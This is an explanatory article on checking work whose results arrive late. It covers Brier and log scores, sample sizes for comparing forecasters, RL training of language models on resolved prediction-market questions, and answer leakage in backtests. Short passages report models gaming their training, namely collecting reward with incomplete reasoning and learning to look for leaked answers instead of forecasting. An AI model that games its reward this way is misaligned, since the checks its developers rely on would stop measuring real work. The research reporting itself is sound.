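# Delayed ground truth: checking forecasts, investments, policies and AI advice by how they turn out

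## What it means to check work whose result comes later

In statistics and machine learning, ground truth is the correct answer used to check a piece of work. Sometimes that answer comes late. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but a political forecaster may wait years for an election, and pension fund managers may not learn how good their choices were until the members retire. Delay is a problem for AI developers because they train systems largely by grading their answers, and the systems learn little from work that nobody can grade for years. It is also a problem for users, who want to judge an AI system's advice before they live with the consequences.

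Other work can be checked immediately. A mathematician who writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean can run a program that checks every step and gives the same result each time. A programmer can run a unit test, a short program that calls a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. A forecast made in October that a party has a 60% chance of winning in November cannot be checked until the votes are counted. Even then, a loss does not show that 60% was wrong, because a party with a 60% chance loses four times in ten.

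### Why AI training has favoured instant checks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes between rewards from a learned judge, which is a second model that imitates human preferences, and rewards from a program that runs a unit test or checks for an exact match with a known answer. Rewards from such a program are called verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists their usual domains as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games that can be won or lost.

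That definition does not require the check to be quick. The case for speed is practical, and the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes it directly. Its "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the score can rank one decent solution above another. Training consists of many small adjustments, so slow scores allow fewer adjustments and noisy scores provide less information for each. The evidence for the law comes mostly from the history of AI benchmarks, so it is more a rule of thumb than a measured relationship. An election forecast does well on agreement, since people generally accept the count, but badly on speed and noise.

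Practice has followed the same lines. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, observe that developers have mainly applied verifiable rewards to problems with deterministic, instantly checkable answers, whereas forecasting offers "only sparse, lagged supervision". (They went ahead anyway, using questions that had already resolved, which removes the wait but brings other problems.)

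An instant check can still be a poor one. A model may write code that passes every test but is wrong, because the tests missed the case that fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of that training method, notes that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A late result has an advantage here, because an election forecast is checked against the election result itself, while a test suite is only a stand-in for working software.

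### Scoring a probability

The standard way to mark a probability comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever earned a good mark instead of what they expected. The Brier score, in its modern form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and its numbers are twice as large.)

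The main alternative, the logarithmic (log) score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The same forecast of 0.7 scores about 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two scores differ most at the extremes. If an event that the forecaster called impossible happens, the penalty is 1 point on the Brier scale and infinite on the log scale. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

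Statisticians call both of them strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she really believes, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². So:

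expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is noise that no forecaster can reduce, because it does not contain p. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it "irreducible randomness". The noise is largest, at 0.25, for events with an even chance, and close to zero for events that are almost certain to happen or not to happen. For that reason Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning averages 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning averages 0.25, though both are only repeating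 the local average.

A plausible-looking scoring rule can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. This happens if the score is the plain distance between forecast and result, without squaring, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance then expects to score 0.48 by reporting 60% but 0.40 by reporting 100%.

Forecasters can also have reason to misstate their probabilities when the scoring rule is sound. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football forecasting tournaments in the mathematics department at York. A prize for first place would tempt players in second or third to make wild forecasts near the end, since only a lucky jump could win. MacKay, who was leading with a few games to go, submitted cautious probabilities to protect the lead. A bonus keeps forecasters honest only if it rises in proportion to the score, so a bonus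 for crossing a threshold gives them a reason to misreport.

Calibration is different from accuracy, though people often confuse the two. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were overconfident. But calibration alone is of little use. In a smaller example, Brier took ten forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times. Saying 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones, scored 0.095. A low Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

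### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Because of the noise term, the worse of two forecasters can be more likely to get the better score on a single question. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 on every question, forecaster A always says 0.6, and forecaster B always says 0.7. A is exactly right, but B gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time.

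A scores better only on average. B's score is better by 0.07 when the event happens, and A's is better by 0.13 when it does not, so A's average advantage is 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01 per question. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the variance of such a gap as 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the event's probability and b and p are the two forecasts. Here the variance is 0.0096, so the standard deviation, the typical spread from question to question, is about 0.098, nearly ten times A's average advantage.

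Averaging shrinks the spread, but only with the square root of the number of questions. The standard error of the average gap is 0.098 divided by that square root, and by convention a gap counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which luck alone would produce about one time in twenty. With 370 independent questions, A's expected advantage sits exactly at that line. Since actual results scatter around the expected one, a test of that size would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 750 questions. The requirement depends steeply on how wrong B is:

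| B's forecast (true probability 0.6) | A's average advantage | Questions to reach 1.96 standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | about 1,480 | about 3,010 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | about 370 | about 750 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | about 90 | about 190 |

Halving B's error quadruples the number of questions needed. Switching to the log score hardly helps, since comparing A and B still takes about 350 questions instead of 370 to reach the same threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation for language model tests in general, before deciding how many questions to write.

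Real contests often fall well short of these numbers. MacKay won the 2010 York tournament, which covered 64 World Cup matches, by an average margin of 0.002. That is about a tenth of the margin MacKay suggests as strong evidence that the winner is also the best forecaster. Current AI research has the same problem. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another, in four arrangements, on the 202 questions available from a Metaculus tournament. An effect on the log score had to be at least 0.023 in the most favourable arrangement, and 0.061 in the least favourable, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The observed effects ranged from 0.008 to 0.022. One was statistically significant, and the other three are compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

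All these calculations assume independent questions, so a raw count of questions can make a test look stronger than it is. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training a model on prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens), draws 5,232 questions from 869 events. One match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid supplies three of them, a win for either side and a tie, and the result settles all three. The effective sample size for telling two forecasters apart lies somewhere between 869 and 5,232.

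A single forecast can barely be checked, but a forecaster who has made several hundred independent forecasts can be checked fairly strictly. This holds for one forecaster, or for two picked in advance, but not for the top performers picked from a large group after testing.

Among 1,000 forecasters with no real edge over a benchmark such as the market price, about 23 will beat it by more than two standard errors through luck alone. Anyone who sees only those 23 records can't tell them from the records of skilled forecasters. The remedy is to test them on new questions, because on average fewer than one of the 23 would do that well again, while skilled forecasters would mostly keep doing well.

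Aldous shows that luck can outweigh skill even when skill varies widely. In a simulated tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, where the typical error ranged from zero to 30 percentage points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same, nearly correct answers, so they got similar scores. Among the many contestants with moderate errors, a few scored higher because their errors happened to point towards what occurred. The effect weakened when Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters. The simulation made contestants' errors independent, whereas real people who read the same news tend to go wrong together. Aldous also cites research on superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy, who stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row, which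 lucky winners fail to do.

### Four obstacles

Noise is one of four things that stand between a piece of work and a fair mark for it.

Delay is the time between the work and its result. The verifier's law essay gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in one sentence but which would take years to test. Delay is less of a problem than it looks when many questions can run at the same time, since 750 one-year forecasts still take only one year. But it slows learning, because a forecaster or AI model that changes its method after the first results must wait another year to find out whether the change helped.

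Noise is the part of a result that is due to chance. A family that hears there is a 10% chance of rain, goes on a picnic and gets soaked has learned almost nothing about the quality of the forecast. The only remedy is to check more results, which isn't always possible, as when a government joins a currency union and gets just one.

The missing counterfactual is the result that would have followed a different decision. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new operation she would have died after one year, but nobody can observe that, so her case alone cannot show that the standard treatment was the right choice. Statisticians call this inability to observe both results the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing Joyce with other patients can help, but the comparison may be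 confounded, meaning that a third factor influences both the decision and the result. If surgeons reserve the new operation for their sickest patients, more people may die after it than after the standard treatment, even if it saves lives. The missing counterfactual is a problem for decisions but mostly not for plain forecasts of events such as rain, because rival forecasts can be checked against the same outcome.

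Credit assignment means deciding which of many earlier choices deserves the credit or blame for a later result. A restaurant owner who changes the chef, the menu and the prices in one spring cannot tell from the autumn takings which change helped. This problem is separate from the missing counterfactual, because even comparing the restaurant with an identical one that had changed nothing would show only the combined effect of the three changes.

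The four obstacles, and one further worry about the person or system under judgment, turn into questions that apply to any work with a late result:

1. When does the result arrive?
2. How noisy is it?
3. Is there a fair comparison?
4. Can anyone tie the result to a particular decision?
5. Can the one whose work is on trial influence the result?

The fifth question is easy to answer for the York tournament, since no mathematician there could change the score of a World Cup match. But a sales director who forecasts the department's own sales can hit the number by pressing customers to order early. If the director does that, a near-perfect Brier score would reflect control over sales as much as foresight.

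## Training a model on forecasting questions that have already resolved

A language model's training text stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Its trainers can ask it to forecast events that happened after that date and check the answers immediately, because they can look up the outcomes. For example, they can ask it to predict the winner of an election held three months after the cutoff.

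Forecasters have long tested their methods on past data, a practice called backtesting. Since 2025, several groups have also used past events to train language models by reinforcement learning.

### From a resolved question to an update

The method Turtel and colleagues used in 2025 is still the basic one. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with each question's opening date, closing date and result. Typical questions were whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19, or whether Southampton would win on a given evening. Prediction markets are a convenient source because someone has already written each question, set the rules for settling it and recorded the answer.

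For each question, they drew a random date between its opening and scheduled close, and treated the forecast as due on that date. They searched for news headlines published before then and put them in the prompt, since a human forecaster could have read them. Later headlines had to be left out to avoid temporal leakage.

The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different forecast each time. The trainer collects several forecasts of the same event, often four or eight, and can give each a Brier score against the actual result.

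The trainer subtracts the average score of the four forecasts from each forecast's score. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for forecasts that did better than average. A training step then makes the text that led to those forecasts slightly more likely and the text that led to the others slightly less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that AI developers had already used widely for mathematics. Subtracting the average keeps the difficulty of the question out of the update. If a surprise result gives all four forecasts a bad score, the average is bad too, and only the differences between the forecasts affect the update.

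The worse of two forecasts often scores better on a single question, so training on one result can still make the model worse. The trainer relies on thousands of questions to average out these errors. The essay *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* compares the problem with ordinary language-model training, where a model is sometimes penalized for a good prediction of the next word because that word was a typo. The remedy there is to make large updates early in training and smaller ones later. The essay's author, who has trained several forecasting models, considers the problem solved.

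Turtel and colleagues trained the model on the questions in date order and used each one only once. Training on a question moves the model towards the actual outcome, so on a second pass it could score well by recalling that outcome without weighing any evidence. They report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Date order also gives some protection against leaked information. Any result the model learned from a January question was public by March, so a human forecaster answering a March question could have known it too.

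Other trainers have broken this rule without obvious damage. The published recipe from Thinking Machines makes two passes over 1,024 training questions. On later questions kept out of training, the Brier score of its smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 0.200 to 0.174 during the first pass, rose to 0.193 midway through the second, and ended at 0.171. Always forecasting the average frequency of "yes" in the training questions would have scored 0.229. The second pass improved the final score only slightly, and the rise midway through may reflect the problem Turtel and colleagues describe or just unstable training.

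### What a small model gained

Turtel and colleagues' model had 14 billion parameters, small even in 2025. In a second experiment they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated, mostly from news articles. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 and the trained one 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model and a leading one at the time, scored 0.202. The market price at the moment of each forecast scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the small model and the market.

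The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which usually improves a score by itself. Another version of the trained model scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was small enough that it could be due to chance. The improvement in calibration is clearer. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.062 for the trained model, 0.093 for o1 and 0.043 for the market.

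Turtel and colleagues also turned the forecasts into simulated bets. A Polymarket share pays $1 if the event it names happens, so its price serves as the market's probability. The simulation bought one "yes" share when the model's probability was above the price and one "no" share when it was below, adding a cent for fees. The trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for the bets based on o1.

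The model's forecasts made money against the market despite having a worse Brier score, because each bet depended only on which side of the market price the forecast fell. A model whose probabilities are often too far off can still pick the right side more often than the price implies. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

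By a rough calculation, if every price were right and the questions were independent, chance would typically move the total from 1,265 such bets by up to about $17, so a profit of $52 is hard to explain as luck. The $13 lead over o1 is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would typically move the gap between the two models by about $15 if they took opposite sides on just one question in five. The untrained model also made a profit, so part of the money may have come from systematic errors in that period's prices. Simulated bets also always go through at the last quoted price, but a real trader may not find a seller at that price.

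### Why dividing by the spread makes a forecaster overconfident

When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, it made too many extreme forecasts. They found that 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000.

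The cause was that standard GRPO subtracts the group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the extreme bins.

The division does little harm in mathematics because a problem has one fixed answer, so the divisor changes the size of the training step but not which answers it favors. But an uncertain event can turn out two ways, and the divisor is different for each outcome.

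Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's four sampled forecasts are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is minus the Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.1275. If it does not, they are −0.25, −0.36, −0.49 and −0.81, with an average of −0.4775. Subtracting each outcome's average from its rewards gives the second and third columns of the table. The fourth column is the average of those two columns, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3.

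| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 0.7 has the highest expected advantage, so training pushes the model towards it. The forecast of 0.9 has a small positive advantage 70% of the time and a large negative one 30% of the time, so its average advantage is negative.

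Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it does not, because a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores far below the others. The division therefore scales up the gains more than twice as much as the losses. The forecast of 0.9 now has an expected value of 0.7 × 1.33 − 0.3 × 1.58, or about +0.46, and training pushes the model towards it instead.

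Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the model ends up aiming at. Each possible result counts in proportion to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that result. In the example the two weights are 0.7/0.088 = 7.9 and 0.3/0.210 = 1.4, so training treats the event as if it had a chance of about 0.85. (The formula is exact only for large groups.)

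The bias also reinforces itself, because as the model's forecasts rise, the spread of rewards under the unlikely result grows and further weakens the penalty for bold forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested where this leads with a toy model that had to learn the frequencies of 20 kinds of event. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest probability the model could state, depending only on whether the true frequency was below or above 50%. The calibration error was 0.24, against 0.002 without the division.

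They then trained a real language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In both experiments the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% was nearly the same either way, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the fault. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model, under both the Brier and the log score.

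Without the division, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or produced gibberish, so they added penalties for nonsense, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme bins.

### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions because people have to write each one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, add that markets lean towards a few topics, such as US politics and cryptocurrency prices, and that most of their questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons badly still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. A language model can instead write questions from dated news articles.

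Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, freeze a news archive at some date and generate a question about an event whose outcome should be known later. A separate language model with access to later news determines what happened, and the trainers discard questions that it cannot settle with confidence. This second model can be wrong, which adds noise, but it never receives the forecasts, so the model in training cannot influence its answer.

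They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions, with horizons from days to several weeks. On the 293 test questions that people had written for Metaculus, the training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the 32-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.239, so combining forecasts does not explain the gain.

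However, the model started out barely better than answering 50% to every question. The comparison also includes only other models, so it does not show how close the trained model came to Metaculus's human forecasters.

Chandak and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no format and used questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A language model drafted 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and a second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After further filters, 52,183 remained. The conference version, *Curating the Future* (2026), stresses that this selection makes the questions useful. Many drafts gave away the answer in the background text, and a model trained on them became a worse forecaster, probably because it learned to look for the leaked answer.

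A question without a list of options needs a different score. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. (A small language model decides whether two names mean the same person, and a manual check found it correct at least 95% of the time.) If the answer has a true chance c of being right:

expected score = c[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c)q²
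= 2cq − q²

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals its real confidence c. But that maximum is only c², which is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for declining to answer. After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40% of questions.

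The remedy was to add a full point for a correct answer, which raises the expected value of the same guess to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still gets the highest expected score by reporting its true confidence. Training on the extra point alone made calibration worse, because it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

Chandak and colleagues tested the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. They made these questions from news outlets they had not used for the training questions. The model roughly matched much larger commercial models on accuracy and Brier score, although a test this small would miss fairly large differences. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks of factual and scientific questions that don't involve forecasting, which suggests the training partly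 taught it a general skill of judging how likely an answer is to be right.

Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to a larger model that does its own searching. The Brier score, on the original scale of 0 to 2, got worse on one of their two sets of test questions, from 0.731 to 0.765, and improved on the other, from 0.612 to 0.583. They suspect that training with ready-made articles taught the model to search too little, since it searched and read about a third less than the untrained model.

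### Runs that train the search as well

In the early runs, the trainers collected the news for each question beforehand. Mantic, a forecasting company, describes the limits of that approach in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). It trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, then a leading model. On this scale, 0 equals always forecasting 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points instead of 7. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* similarly reports that performance levelled off at a point that depended on how much background information came with each question.

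In newer runs, the model therefore searches for its own evidence during training, in an archive that hides everything after the forecast date. The largest such run from the second half of 2026 is the AlphaBet project, in which Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with 106 billion parameters, released in July 2025. It forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved, each time searching only articles published by then. On 230 events from the following three months, its Brier score (again on the scale that runs to 2) fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of events for which its top answer was right rose from 42% to 51%.

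Training on forecasts from several dates per event worked better than using one date per event, which reached only 0.668. The gain was 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the result and 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before it. Using several dates gave the model 3,965 forecasts to practice on, but these still covered only 1,028 results.

Ye and colleagues also tested what the model had learned by giving the same group of models the articles found by the trained and untrained versions. Each model forecast slightly better from the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the two versions themselves forecast from identical articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, and with no articles it scored better by 0.035. Training had therefore made the model somewhat better at finding articles, but most of the gain came from assigning better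 probabilities. The trained model's forecasts were still worse than the market's.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with web search inside the training loop, and report that it beat every leading model they tested. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 265 test questions, a gap of 0.002 is too small to show which model is better, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The questions were deliberately hard, because Afifi and colleagues left out any whose market price implied a nearly certain answer, but the market price still scored 0.189 on them. Training did improve calibration, cutting the error from 0.185 to 0.128. It also made the model more reliable at giving a forecast,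 which the untrained model failed to do on about a fifth of the questions and the trained one almost always did.

Later runs have used bigger models but far fewer questions than the 110,000 used in 2025. The variety of questions may matter more than their number. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* reports that training on heavily traded market questions brought quick gains on similar questions but carried over poorly to others. The author guesses that this is because popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find somebody else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself.

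### How far resolved questions reach

The same approach works for recorded results other than news events. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of machine-learning methods from public leaderboards and trained a small model to predict which method in each pair had scored higher. Both methods had run on the same benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer than real decisions usually allow. Simple training on the right answers reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

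Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 71.4%, but only after the model had been trained on examples of such reasoning. Without them, it learned to collect the reward while leaving its reasoning incomplete. Some of the papers may have been in the models' original training text. Mule and colleagues removed names and dates from the descriptions to reduce the risk that the models would recognize them.

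Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that outcomes are a poor training signal because they don't separate sound reasoning from luck. They examined 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions and found that attempts with clear reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They instead reward the steps of the forecast, using a second language model that does not know the outcome to grade the search, the handling of evidence and the reasons for each change of probability. The model's Brier score on one live benchmark improved from 0.198 before training to 0.151 after.

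The objection is partly right for a single question, but 30 questions is a small sample, and training on outcomes only requires that results be informative on average. Chai and colleagues used marks for reasoning in every version they trained, so they cannot tell whether the same model would have learned more from results. Their mathematical argument for marking the reasoning steps also assumes that the marks agree on average with the final scores, which can be confirmed only with resolved questions.

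Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, object to any use of old questions, and their system waits for new ones to resolve. At 8:00 each evening, the model forecasts events that should resolve the next day. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results and updates the model. The system draws on about 2,000 candidate questions a day and keeps 500. Three open models improved over successive rounds. The answers cannot leak because they don't exist yet when the model forecasts. But a daily cycle suits only questions that resolve within a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas tomorrow will fall within a given two-degree range.

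Resolved questions allow longer horizons than that, but no longer than the time since the cutoff. A trainer gets thousands of results, each noisy but mostly independent of the others, for events days, weeks or at most some months ahead. In the AlphaBet run, the last training question came seven months after the model's release. Questions with distant deadlines do not lengthen the horizon. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and it has already resolved, the answer is almost always yes, so a model trained on such questions would learn to overestimate how likely events are.

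The stock of usable questions also shrinks with every new model, because a model with a later training cutoff may have read how past questions turned out. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of questions becomes less useful in this way, so they keep generating new ones from the news.

OpenForecaster's forecasts for 2025 to 2028 contradicted one another less often after training, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Training a model on ten-year forecasts and real results would require a capable model whose training text stops ten years ago.

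## Testing AI forecasters on past questions and in live tournaments

Testers, like trainers, favor resolved questions because they can score the answers immediately. Asking about events that have not happened yet, as in the FutureWorld runs, prevents answers from leaking but means waiting weeks or months for results.

Testing a model on past questions is fast, but it measures foresight only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. This is easy to ensure for a formula that predicts rainfall from old weather records. It is harder for a language model, which is trained on a large part of the internet and often searches the web before answering, so it may have access to the outcome.

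### Where a replay leaks

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) trace the leaks to the model's memory, its search results and the way testers choose questions. They argue that these leaks may have inflated earlier reports of models matching human forecasters.

A published knowledge cutoff does not rule out a leak from memory. Developers give the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and it may cover only the main body of training text. Material that they add later, such as users' preferences between answers, can carry newer facts. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city, November 15 in San Francisco. (It may have guessed, since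 the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

The release date is a safer limit because developers normally don't change a model's weights after release. But a test that uses only later events can't start until enough of them have resolved, so it loses part of the speed advantage of replaying past questions.

Telling a model to ignore what happened after the forecast date does not work reliably. *OracleProto* (2026) cites two studies in which neither giving a model a historical date nor telling it to ignore known outcomes restored its earlier state of knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that the instruction to ignore later knowledge is least reliable when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model asked to forecast summer air travel as if it were January 2020 may leave out the actual figure but still guess low because it knows about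 the pandemic.

Testers can also try to measure leakage rather than prevent it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sorts questions by how long before or after the model's training cutoff they resolved. Only answers to questions resolved before the cutoff can leak, so unusually low error on those questions is a warning sign. The method has to adjust for each question's difficulty, for instance by using the human crowd's forecast at the time. It also has to account for distance from the cutoff, because even a forecaster with no leaked answers is better informed about some periods than others.

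Leaks from search are easier to demonstrate. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize. Such leaks can happen because publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars show current headlines, and search engines often have no record of when a page first appeared.

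A search engine's ranking can also leak information about the future, even if every page it returns is old. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently lists the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who saw this ranking would learn that a virus laboratory was going to matter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the forecast date. With Google's filter on, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of questions, and a page gave the answer directly for 41%. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. When gpt-oss-120b made forecasts using the leaky pages, its Brier score was 0.10, compared with 0.24 using clean ones. Always answering 50% scores 0.25,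 so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

Filtering out pages that reveal the outcome after the search is only a partial fix, because the filter misses some and removing the others can distort the test. Suppose an article said in March that a merger would fail, and the newspaper updated it in June to report that the merger went through. A filter that removes the article also removes the wrong prediction, which would have misled a real forecaster in March, so the model looks better than it would have been.

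The choice of questions can leak answers even when a model sees no text from the future. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can include it in a replay because the answer is already known to be no. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", which nobody could have confirmed yet. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a model that knew when they had resolved. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could already have confirmed every possible answer, though this leaves fewer questions.

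Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a similar fault, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting these patterns. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Other questions that forecasters could reasonably have faced are missing, which is harder to spot. For example, if a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so hardly anybody generates a question about its revenue later that year, though someone could reasonably have asked one in 2024.

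### Freezing what the model can read

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search with frozen copies of the web that carry reliable dates. Some test builders already do this by collecting web pages when they write the questions and letting the model search only those pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest also using an old search tool, or one that only matches words, so that later events don't affect its ranking. A simpler tool finds worse evidence, however, so the test may understate what the model could do.

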